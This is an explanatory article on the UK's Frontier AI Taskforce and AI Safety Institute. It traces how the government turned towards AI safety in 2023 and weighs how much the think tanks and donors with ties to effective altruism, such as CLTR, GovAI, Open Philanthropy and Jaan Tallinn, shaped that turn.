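# Effective altruism and the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

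## What did the UK set up in 2023, and what counts as a link to effective altruism?

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is a British government body that tests the most advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created in 2023. Sunak launched the institute at the end of the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Some of the think tanks, non-profits and advisers around these bodies had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement begun around Oxford that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to risks from AI. Press reports claimed that "doomers", a mostly hostile word for people who think AI may well cause a catastrophe, had shaped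 the prime minister's agenda. The government disputed this. Judging the claim requires knowing the order of events and being careful about what counts as a tie, because the ties in question ranged from large grants to only a shared worry.

### From a taskforce on adoption to an institute for safety

The government first announced a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023, in an update of its foreign and security strategy. Foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of tasks. The government announced the funding on 24 April in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. The Foundation Model Taskforce would spend an initial £100 million on infrastructure for these models and on procurement for public services, with the first pilots due within six months.

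The purpose at that point was largely economic. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capability, roughly systems under British control, and they wanted businesses to adopt the technology widely. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised to put safety and reliability first, but her stated reason was that the public and businesses would not adopt technology they did not trust.

By 18 June, when the government named Ian Hogarth as chair, its emphasis had shifted towards safety. Hogarth was a technology investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report. The government's notice of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before a global AI safety summit that Britain would host later that year, and no longer mentioned pilots in public services.

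On 7 September the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" was the government's term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Ministers said in a written statement of 19 September, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating "systems which could pose significant risks to public safety and global security". They still listed British AI capability and public-sector uses among its aims, alongside safety research. Viscount Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, likewise said the Taskforce's mission was both to support the safe development and use of models and to evaluate risks at the frontier. He added that it was not competing with AI companies to build frontier models.

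Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and to the secretary of state at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the team. Few people who come into government from outside report so directly to the prime minister. Otherwise, as Hogarth described it in the first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), the taskforce followed the ordinary rules of government, with the department's top civil servant answering for its spending and the department's ministers answering to Parliament.

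The use of the £100 million had also changed. On 12 September, Hogarth told a House of Lords inquiry, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), that in his first eleven weeks the money had gone mainly on bringing researchers into government. DSIT had employed only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, told the same hearing that the £100 million covered five years, and thought it small compared with the roughly £7 billion a year for UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. In April, ministers had set no such period and had only called the money "initial".

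The Bletchley summit dealt with risks that the most powerful AI systems create or make much worse. Ministers reported in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that 28 governments had signed the summit's Bletchley Declaration, a statement of mutual understanding about frontier AI and its risks. Governments and leading companies also agreed on a plan to test frontier models before and after release. Participants disagreed about which risks should come first.

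By then Sunak had announced the Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to the Lords committee, dated his announcement to 26 October, and AISI launched on 2 November. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), a policy paper for Parliament, gave AISI three functions: to evaluate advanced systems, to do basic research on safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. AISI would not be a regulator or decide what regulation the government adopted. The Taskforce's two other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability, stayed in DSIT. Ministers had funded the team in April largely to spread AI through the economy, but by November it had become a body for safety alone. They also promised to keep its funding at the 2024–25 level every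 year for the rest of the decade, provided that the need continued.

The UK government used "safety" to cover more than the risk of extinction. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers described risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, which they called the most unlikely but extreme case. They also admitted in the policy paper that "frontier AI" was a contested term.

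In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) credited Sunak and Donelan with the decision to make the team permanent. He presented the decision as an outcome of the summit and the preparations for it, though Sunak had announced the institute six days before the summit opened.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and the money

Oxford academics coined the name "effective altruism" in 2011. Roytburg (2025), in the *Fortune* article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, names the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord as the founders. Effective altruists compare causes by how much good a given sum of money or career can do in each. Many of them give to global health or work against factory farming and have no special interest in AI.

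Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The possible size of the future population connects the two ideas. If the future could hold a trillion people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, more than almost any charity can hope to save today.

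Müller and Spielkamp criticise this step in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They object that the probabilities are personal judgements about events without precedent, and that multiplying them by enormous populations gives a false air of precision. Worse, they argue, once the far future counts for so much, no present wrong can outweigh it, not even a violation of human rights. Their objections have force against their target, a strong form of longtermism which holds that effects in the far future should dominate our decisions. But people can worry about AI without being longtermists. If someone puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 1 per cent, the expected loss is 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, without counting future generations.

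Worry about AI is also older than effective altruism. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff, begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans, and the institute turned to the dangers only in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the dangers much better known. The "rationalists", a subculture devoted to better reasoning, grew around Yudkowsky's writings and the blog LessWrong, and effective altruism had a growing influence on them in the 2010s.

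According to Campos and Schiff, people from the EA movement took over the lead from about 2015. They thought the technical problem was less hopeless than Yudkowsky did and expected AI to improve gradually, so working closely with the companies and learning along the way made sense to them. Campos and Schiff single out Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic; and Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023.

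Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, spends mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It began a programme on AI risk in 2016, and by 2023 it had granted about $330 million worldwide for academic research, fellowships, conferences and new organisations in the field. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it rapidly increased its grants for AI policy and governance. The British government's £100 million, about $125 million at the time, was a single announcement worth more than a third of what Open Philanthropy had granted over some seven years. The Taskforce did not need donors' money to exist, but donors could pay for people who already had proposals ready when ministers began to ask.

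Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process he mainly finances. The FTX Foundation distributed money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors. The exchange collapsed in November 2022. FTX money could have helped build up a group in London that spring, but it had stopped five months before the Taskforce had a budget.

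### Four kinds of link

People call someone "linked to" effective altruism based on very different facts. The examples below use a made-up think tank, the Wharfside Institute.

- A funding tie is money from an EA donor. Open Philanthropy pays half of Wharfside's budget. (A real case is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank with grants from such donors.)
- A career tie is work at a body that EA donors fund. An analyst spends two years at Wharfside and then takes a job at DSIT.
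- A stated tie is a person's own identification with the movement. An official who has never set foot in Wharfside writes on her website that she is an effective altruist.
- A shared concern is agreement about AI risk without any of these. A retired virologist, who lives on his pension and knows nobody in the movement, warns a minister that AI could help someone to make a biological weapon.

None of these facts proves another. The grant to Wharfside shows that Open Philanthropy thought it worth funding, but not what the analyst believes, since she may have gone there because Wharfside was hiring. Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which does not show that OpenAI's engineers are longtermists. It is hard to infer even a donor's beliefs from their donations. The investor Peter Thiel was once the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, yet Müller and Spielkamp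 cite him as believing that technology, including AI, is stagnating, and as fearing world government more than AI.

Sharing views with effective altruists doesn't make someone an effective altruist either. AlgorithmWatch wants governments to consider long-term risks and to use evidence to do good. Müller and Spielkamp themselves describe these as positions that longtermists and effective altruists hold, but they spend most of their paper attacking both schools. In 2023 hundreds of professors and the heads of the top AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it is evidence of concern about AI, but not of membership in any movement.

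David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, treated all of this as one thing in November 2025, when he described a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of EA billionaires who he said had manufactured public distrust of AI. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups, traced much of their money to a handful of donors and put the total at more than $1 billion. Her record of the funding ties may well be right, but those ties alone don't establish a plot. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the reality was more fragmented and "less sinister". He added that the fact that some rich people think a risk is serious is no argument against it, which seems correct.

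Campos and Schiff warn that broad labels mischaracterise many individuals in the field, but they also think the effect of Open Philanthropy's money on the field as a whole is hard to overstate. A donor can shape a field without changing anyone's mind, by funding applicants who already agree with it. After a hundred such choices, only some views have full-time staff. A pattern of funding ties is therefore fairly good evidence of which ideas had plenty of advocates, even though a single tie can be weak evidence about a person.

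### Present, heard, or decisive

A link of any kind doesn't show what the person achieved. Suppose the Wharfside analyst attends a meeting on the summit's agenda. A list of attendees would prove that she was there. If the minister then asks her for a paper and goes through it with officials, minutes or letters might show that she was heard. But she changed a decision only if the minister did something he would not have done without her, which a list of attendees cannot establish and minutes rarely do.

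Effective altruists ask the same question about their own work when they consider its counterfactual impact. Campos and Schiff explain the idea with a researcher, Alice, who wins a grant. The grant's impact is the difference between how far her line of research gets with her and how far it would have got without her. If ten other teams are working on the same problem, that difference may be small, however good her results. The $30 million grant to OpenAI divided the movement on this point, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. Critics held that the grant had helped OpenAI to accelerate a dangerous technology. Defenders replied that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money from others, or sought it slightly earlier, so the grant did little harm and may have gained some influence over safety.

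Advice to a government raises the same difficulty. If AI companies, security officials and famous scientists were all urging the minister to do the same thing, the analyst's paper may have added nothing, or it may have been the one he read.

Müller and Spielkamp skip this step in an American case. Open Philanthropy's technology policy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. They conclude that this "demonstrates direct institutional influence channels". The placement does show a channel, but to learn whether Katz influenced Heinrich, one would have to know what Heinrich thought about AI before Katz arrived, what Katz advised, and whether Heinrich acted differently as a result.

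By 18 June 2023 the UK government had committed to a summit on AI safety and had put safety research first in the Taskforce's work. It did not announce the Taskforce's advisory board, or most of the researchers Hogarth had recruited, until 7 September, so their service there can hardly explain either decision. Some of them may have had access to ministers earlier, in other roles. Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, certainly did, because the government had appointed him in April to advise Sunak and the technology secretary on the Taskforce. All of them were in place early enough to have influenced the later decision to turn the Taskforce into a permanent institute.

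## Which philanthropy-funded groups were working on UK AI policy before 2023?

Four research groups had been advising on British policy for longer than the Taskforce's advisory board, which came too late to explain the government's turn towards safety in June 2023. All four depended partly or mainly on donors who worried about catastrophic risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) worked most directly with officials. The others were the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The four shared authors, board members and a donor, so the same advice from all of them did not amount to four independent opinions.

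### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded CLTR under the name Alpenglow in 2019 or 2020 (accounts differ). Its legal name remained Alpenglow Group Limited, and the early grants appear under that name.

Both founders came from government. Mercer, a lawyer by training, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and had written speeches in its secretary of state's office. Before that, he helped to run a London public affairs consultancy, according to his profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, according to her profile there. Both were well placed to know which officials could act on alarming AI research, which the researchers themselves may not know.

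The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has a link to effective altruism beyond money. On its *About* page, its staff name "some of the ideas of effective altruism" as one of several inspirations, alongside social justice and the risk management of private companies. They single out the idea that a problem deserves attention if it is important, few people are working on it, and more work could make a difference. The tie is stated but limited, since a person can apply this idea without accepting longtermism.

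An early entry about the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) on the EA Forum, the movement's online forum, listed the group's fields as AI, biosecurity and climate change. Government risk management later replaced climate change. This field covers how a state identifies dangers, assigns responsibility for them and checks that somebody has prepared.

CLTR calls the dangers it works on "extreme risks", meaning high-impact threats with a global reach. The term is broader than "existential risk" and would cover a pandemic that killed 800 million people even if humanity fully recovered.

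The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) says on its *Our Work* page that much of its work consists of workshops, briefings and reports for the government. In the spring of 2024, for example, its staff sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft risk assessments. They also look for flaws in planned policies and help to place experts in government. Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher who later joined CLTR, praised it for "turning academic expertise into real policy impact" in an announcement preserved on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

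CLTR's influence is hard to prove or rule out because private advice leaves few traces. It published fairly few documents before 2023: a long report in June 2021, followed by a joint paper on national resilience, a submission on computing power, a set of policy proposals in September 2022, and evidence to two inquiries that winter, one on AI governance and one on foreign and security policy.

### *Future Proof*

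*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) argued that Britain should prepare for the next disaster before the public lost the will to act that Covid-19 had created. The report aimed its proposals at the government's coming spending review and put a price on many of them.

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, was a lead author with Mercer and Dannreuther, and eight others contributed. Whittlestone, whom CLTR later lent to the government, wrote the AI chapter with Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Jade Leung of OpenAI. Haydn Belfield and Sam Hilton, both attached to the Cambridge centre, covered research funding and risk management, and three researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute wrote on biosecurity. Leung and Cassidy Nelson, one of the biosecurity researchers, also sat on CLTR's board. Leung later took senior posts in government.

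Ord and colleagues left out climate change and nuclear weapons, the best-known extreme risks, because policymakers gave AI and biosecurity much less attention. This reflects the effective altruists' test of whether a problem is neglected. If Ord and colleagues had ranked risks only by potential damage, they would have had no reason to leave out nuclear war.

The AI chapter dealt with more than extinction. Its authors sorted the dangers into misuse, such as faked videos in politics; accidents, such as a self-driving car that misreads a road; and slow changes to society, including entrenched discrimination, mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies. They added that a human-level AI which did not share human values would be an extreme risk, and cited a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median guess for human-level AI was 2040. But their recommendations mostly concerned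 systems that existed or were close:

- The government should be able to track progress in AI and anticipate its effects, at £600,000 a year.
- It should bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service, through a scheme modelled on an American one called TechCongress, at £1.5 million a year.
- It should promise to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and persuade other countries to do the same.
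- It should test computer and AI systems for weaknesses throughout their working lives, at £200,000 a year. The authors had defence particularly in mind.
- The Ministry of Defence should change its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which was so demanding that no system then in development could meet it.

Belfield's chapter added a much larger proposal, a pool of computing power that researchers could use free for AI safety or socially useful applications, which would have cost about £35 million a year. The annual costs in the report's summary add up to about £53 million, two-thirds of it for computing. The chapter also recommended more public funding for technical research, such as how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and how to inspect their inner workings.

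The longest chapter was on risk management. In the latest National Risk Register, the expected death toll from a new infectious disease other than influenza was up to 100, and Covid-19 had by then killed tens of thousands of people in Britain. The chapter proposed a structure that is standard in industry, known as "three lines of defence". Small units inside departments would manage particular risks from day to day. A Chief Risk Officer would check that the plans were good enough and assign each risk to a minister, so Parliament would know who was responsible if, for example, nobody had planned for a failure of the electricity grid. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute would audit the whole system. The structure would cost £8.3 million a year.

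Ord (2021) proposed the scheme in a paper for his own institute, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, and also sent it to a parliamentary inquiry as written evidence under the title *Three lines of defence*.

*Future Proof* was well received. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended it to leaders around the world. The report's opening pages carried praise from Oliver Letwin, a former Conservative minister; Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary; Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP; and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. Browne and Rees had ties to the Cambridge centre, Browne as a visiting researcher and Rees as a co-founder. Still, politicians from three parties publicly supported the report's argument two years before Sunak took up AI safety.

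Matt Clifford, whom the government appointed in April 2023 to advise Sunak on the Taskforce, had known CLTR's proposals for nearly two years. A week after publication, he interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis on his podcast. In the notes to the episode, *Future Proof*, he wrote that thinking about catastrophic risk seemed "both urgent and important". The interview was mostly about biosecurity, however, and doesn't show where he got his views on AI.

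*Future Proof* did not propose an AI Safety Institute, and none of its five AI recommendations called for a public body to test companies' most advanced models before release. The closest it came was suggesting that researchers could use the pool of computing power to help audit commercial systems.

### Who paid for CLTR

The amounts below come from the funders' records where these exist. The rest come from a later EA Forum entry, which draws partly on CLTR's annual report for 2022.

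| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $1,013,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $885,000 |
| First half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $908,000 |
| By June 2022 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 |
| In the 2022 annual report | A private foundation, unnamed | Over £1 million |
| In the 2022 annual report | Powoki Foundation | $100,000 |
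| Second half of 2023 | Future of Life Institute, through SFF | $769,000 |
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $60,000 |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $1,083,000 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years, plus matching of up to £3 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists grants from Tallinn in 2021 and 2022 totalling $2.8 million, about two-thirds of CLTR's identifiable funding from before 2023. The unnamed foundation gave most of the rest. It concentrates on impact investing, social responsibility and grants that benefit poorer countries, so it doesn't sound like a typical EA donor. CLTR's funding tie in those years was therefore strong, but mostly to Tallinn.

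SFF paid those three grants through the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation. The Centre was only the receiving charity, which takes a donation and passes it on to the group the donor has chosen, so it was not funding the Whitehall think tank itself. By late 2023 Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, was doing this for CLTR.

The $885,000 that CLTR received in SFF's 2021-H2 round suggests that at least one assessor rated it highly and that Tallinn was willing to fund it, but doesn't show that the assessors agreed. The *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) explains the process. Six assessors each estimated how much good every applicant would do with additional money, and revised their estimates as they talked. The donors put a value on following each assessor's judgement. Software combined these numbers into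 suggested grants, which the donors could still adjust. SFF designed the system to favour applicants that at least one assessor was excited about, even if the others were lukewarm.

Tallinn gave $60,000 of the $829,000 awarded in late 2023, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, gave the rest. The full sum is sometimes attributed to SFF. The institute published its notice of the grant, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023), on 6 December, a month after the Bletchley summit.

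The biggest award came later still, when Open Philanthropy gave CLTR £4 million over three years and promised to match other donations up to £3 million. Open Philanthropy's list of awards, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, includes the grant among others labelled 2024. AISI already existed by then, so the money can't have caused anything that Sunak's government decided in 2023. Those decisions may instead have helped CLTR get the grant, since a donor looking for policy groups to support would naturally notice one that had just been close to a major decision. SFF's donors also gave CLTR $527,000 in 2025 and $432,000 in 2026, and promised more if it could raise matching sums.

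### The Oxford and Cambridge groups

GovAI dates its work to 2016. It began as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and left the university in 2021. It researches AI policy and trains people for the field. Open Philanthropy has been its largest funder, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, and Tallinn gave it $844,000 in 2021. In 2023 it still operated under Effective Ventures, the legal umbrella for several EA organisations. GovAI had closer financial and administrative ties to the movement than CLTR did.

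GovAI's public work on British policy before 2023 looks modest. Anderljung contributed to *Future Proof*, and GovAI joined a submission on computing power in 2022. It probably contributed more through its three-month fellowships for early-career researchers, which took on 12 people in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Former fellows have gone to AISI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI Now Institute, which is among the harshest critics of the AI companies, so a fellowship is a career tie to GovAI but evidently not a reliable guide to a person's politics.

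When ministers became interested in AI in 2023, GovAI wrote memos for them and lent staff to DSIT. In its annual report, GovAI called this "the moment we had spent years preparing for", and EA donors had paid for much of that preparation.

*Future Proof* had eleven authors, five of them from the Future of Humanity Institute if one counts Anderljung, whose centre was still part of it. Open Philanthropy had given the institute large grants. SFF lists about $250,000 for the institute's programme for young researchers in late 2020, and roughly twice as much the following year for joint work with a Californian charity that supports university groups. The institute mainly did theoretical work, but Ord had also advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, and the institute had published a proposal for a national biosecurity body.

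Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre with Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, and SFF's donors gave it about $290,000 between 2019 and 2021, including money for joint projects. Its researchers sent evidence to official inquiries, and *Future Proof* drew on their submission about defence procurement when it proposed a regulator for military software. *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022) then applied *Future Proof*'s ideas to a strategy the government was preparing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at the Cambridge centre, so the paper's three authors came from three of the four groups.

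Tallinn also gave $171,000 in 2021 to support the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers. Such groups have no official powers, but they let outside researchers meet sympathetic politicians without waiting for an inquiry.

### A joint submission with OpenAI

In 2022 the government was reviewing Britain's supply of "compute", the processing power needed for large scientific simulations and for training AI models. That August, almost four months before ChatGPT's release, CLTR, GovAI, the Cambridge centre and OpenAI published a joint response to the review, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

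Here three of the four groups were lobbying the British government together with OpenAI. Leung had already worked for OpenAI while sitting on CLTR's board, and Open Philanthropy had already given the company $30 million. Anyone worried about regulatory capture, in which public rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, could fairly ask what OpenAI wanted from the arrangement.

The non-profits had their own reasons to want more public compute. Ord and colleagues had argued the year before that many breakthroughs in AI needed budgets far larger than universities and civil society could afford. Researchers without that compute would struggle to study the safety of such systems or check companies' claims about them. On this argument, public compute would make academics less dependent on companies like OpenAI. A company could have signed because it sincerely supported that aim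 or because a university cluster was no threat to its business.

The review appeared in March 2023 and recommended a national computing resource for AI research. That month the government promised about £900 million for the resource and a new supercomputer, far more than *Future Proof* had asked for. The government would probably have bought a supercomputer without the four signatories, because many physicists, climate scientists and AI researchers with no interest in extreme risks already wanted bigger machines.

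### Claims of success

CLTR and Founders Pledge have counted two government strategies among CLTR's successes, one on AI in defence (2022) and one on biological security (2023). Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* list describes CLTR as giving "direct policy advice to senior officials". Founders Pledge is well informed, but it is also an interested party because it has recommended CLTR to donors since August 2023, funded it and handled its donations. Founders Pledge's claims therefore need checking against what the government published.

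The government's defence policy only weakly matched CLTR's recommendations. In its June 2022 strategy, the Ministry of Defence promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, however it used AI in its strategic systems. CLTR had wanted AI kept out of nuclear command altogether. The ministry's promise is closer to an American commission's recommendation, cited in *Future Proof*, that only humans should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee was still asking the government for a workable definition of autonomous weapons.

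The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 is a better case. In it, ministers promised a Biosecurity Leadership Council, and *Future Proof* had proposed a body with that name. The shared name is decent evidence that somebody in government had read the report, though an official could have modelled the council on the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, as Ord and colleagues had. The strategy would have existed anyway, because the government had announced a review of the previous strategy before *Future Proof* came out, and a parliamentary committee had called for a national biosecurity centre in December 2020. CLTR may have shaped particular commitments, but it did not put the subject on the agenda. CLTR also proposed compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but the government issued only voluntary guidance, in October 2024.

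Ord's proposal for a Chief Risk Officer is the easiest to trace. In December 2021, after he gave evidence, the Lords committee on risk planning recommended a post with the same title. A year later, in its Resilience Framework, the government instead created a Head of Resilience to guide departments and set standards. It did not set up an independent institute to audit them, so ministers adopted a weaker version of what Ord wanted. Even so, other witnesses may have made the same suggestion, since many large companies already have a chief risk officer.

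In the National AI Strategy of September 2021, ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities and goals that people did not intend. *Future Proof* had used much the same language three months earlier. Officials could also have taken the idea from DeepMind, the London AI company, whose founders had talked about such risks for a decade.

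The sentence came with no comparable budget. *Future Proof* estimated that monitoring AI progress, its proposal most like AISI's later work, would cost £600,000 a year. The Taskforce's £100 million, spread over the five years Neil Lawrence mentioned to the Lords, comes to £20 million a year, more than thirty times as much. CLTR's early proposals may help explain why some officials had thought about extreme AI risks before 2023, but they don't explain spending on that scale.

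## Why did Sunak's government turn to extreme AI risks in spring 2023?

British officials had heard about extreme AI risks for years before the government spent much money on them, but then its policy changed quickly. On 29 March 2023, ministers published a white paper on AI that was mostly about growth and innovation. Ten weeks later, on 7 June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

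In spring 2023, Sunak began to talk about different dangers and to want different work from the Taskforce, but his approach to regulation hardly changed. On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the government as still "keenly light touch".

### The March white paper

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply without new laws. Ministers thought it was too early to regulate large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, because doing so might stifle innovation.

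Ministers proposed a central team to watch for dangers that no single regulator covered. They wrote that its work would include "high impact but low probability" risks, and gave existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and AI biosecurity risks as examples. They also called alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend, an important area of research. They suggested tracking how much computing power companies use to train their models, perhaps with a legal duty to report the largest ones. Journalists were therefore a little unfair when they later wrote that ministers had dealt with existential risk in just four words, "high impact, low probability".

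Officials already knew about the extreme risks in March, but they treated them as one item for a risk register. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) found even this encouraging and said they looked forward to advising the government on it. People with links to effective altruism had noticed a small opportunity.

### How safety became the Taskforce's main job

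The people who had called for something like the Taskforce mostly wanted Britain to compete. In February 2023 Adrian Joseph, the chief data and AI officer of the telecoms company BT, told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race". He wanted national investment in large language models because he thought Britain might otherwise lose out to the big technology companies and possibly to China.

When the government announced the Taskforce in March, Tech Monitor described its job as finding ways for foundation models to grow the economy, create jobs and benefit society. Mike Wooldridge of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, welcomed it as a first step towards the sovereign AI his institute had been advocating. These arguments were about competitiveness and public benefit, and did not depend on effective altruism.

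Safety had become more prominent by 24 April, when ministers announced the £100 million. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they said they wanted the Taskforce to act as a "global standard bearer for AI safety". The Cabinet had discussed AI the week before and agreed that regulation was needed to keep people safe. Hogarth was appointed two months later, so the Taskforce's interest in safety did not start with him. But in April ministers were mainly thinking of reliability, such as whether a hospital could trust an AI system to help with diagnosis.

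A month later, the government meant something broader by AI safety. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The Taskforce would still help improve public services, but it would also develop approaches to AI safety that other countries could draw on. When the government named Hogarth as chair on 18 June, it added that the Taskforce's research would inform international safety and security standards.

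Much of the change in official language therefore came between 24 April and 24 May. Whatever started the turn had probably happened by 24 May, so the best-known warning of that spring, the 30 May statement on extinction, is unlikely to have been the first cause.

### The pause letter

In late March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. By mid-April more than 1,800 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the scientist Gary Marcus and Hogarth. The institute had a link to EA donors because it gave money through the same grant process as Jaan Tallinn, but the signatories were a much more mixed group.

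Some of the letter's signatures were fake, and some researchers whose work it cited said they disagreed with it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, mocked the letter and called people with such fears "doomers". The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, responded to the letter by arguing that companies used "hype" about dangerous superintelligence to attract attention and capital. It wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

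Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to lead the European Parliament's work on its AI law, said that Sunak only began sounding the alarm in earnest after the letter, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). But Tudorache was watching from Brussels, and he had a stake in defending a law that European policymakers had worked on for about five years against a British government that preferred not to legislate. Even if he had the order of events right, the letter may not have been the reason. The government's next large announcement on AI was the Taskforce's budget for spreading the technology, which is nearly the opposite of pausing it.

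### Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI"

*We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) appeared in the *Financial Times* on 13 April. It opened with a dinner in London at which an AI researcher told Hogarth that AGI was "possible from now onwards". Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. It did not exist yet, and he thought it very hard to predict when it would, but he feared that it could make the human race obsolete or destroy it.

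Hogarth's argument was about incentives as much as technology. Developers had increased the computing power used to train AI models 100-million-fold in ten years. They did not fully understand the results, because, in Hogarth's words, "We don't really program them — we grow them." Yet in 2021 the leading laboratories employed fewer than 100 people on alignment, about 2 per cent of the staff at DeepMind and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Investors rewarded companies for making AI more capable, and the companies had no agreed way to slow down together. Many of the companies' leaders had privately admitted this to Hogarth, and he believed they would welcome governments stepping in.

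He had several ideas for how to slow the race:

- Governments should question the leaders of AI companies under oath about when they expected to build such systems and what security problems they had found. Independent experts should cross-examine them.
- Governments should regulate access to the most advanced chips before the end of 2023, when companies would have the hardware to train much larger models.
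- The companies should coordinate more closely or even merge their efforts.
- As a thought experiment, he imagined an "Island", a highly secure facility where experts would do all the work on God-like AI. Any attempt elsewhere would be illegal, and no system could leave for commercial use until it was provably safe. His real-world model was Cern, the particle physics laboratory that European governments run together.

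Hogarth also acknowledged the harms that AI was already causing. He mentioned a Belgian man who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and wrote that governments should tackle present and future harms at the same time.

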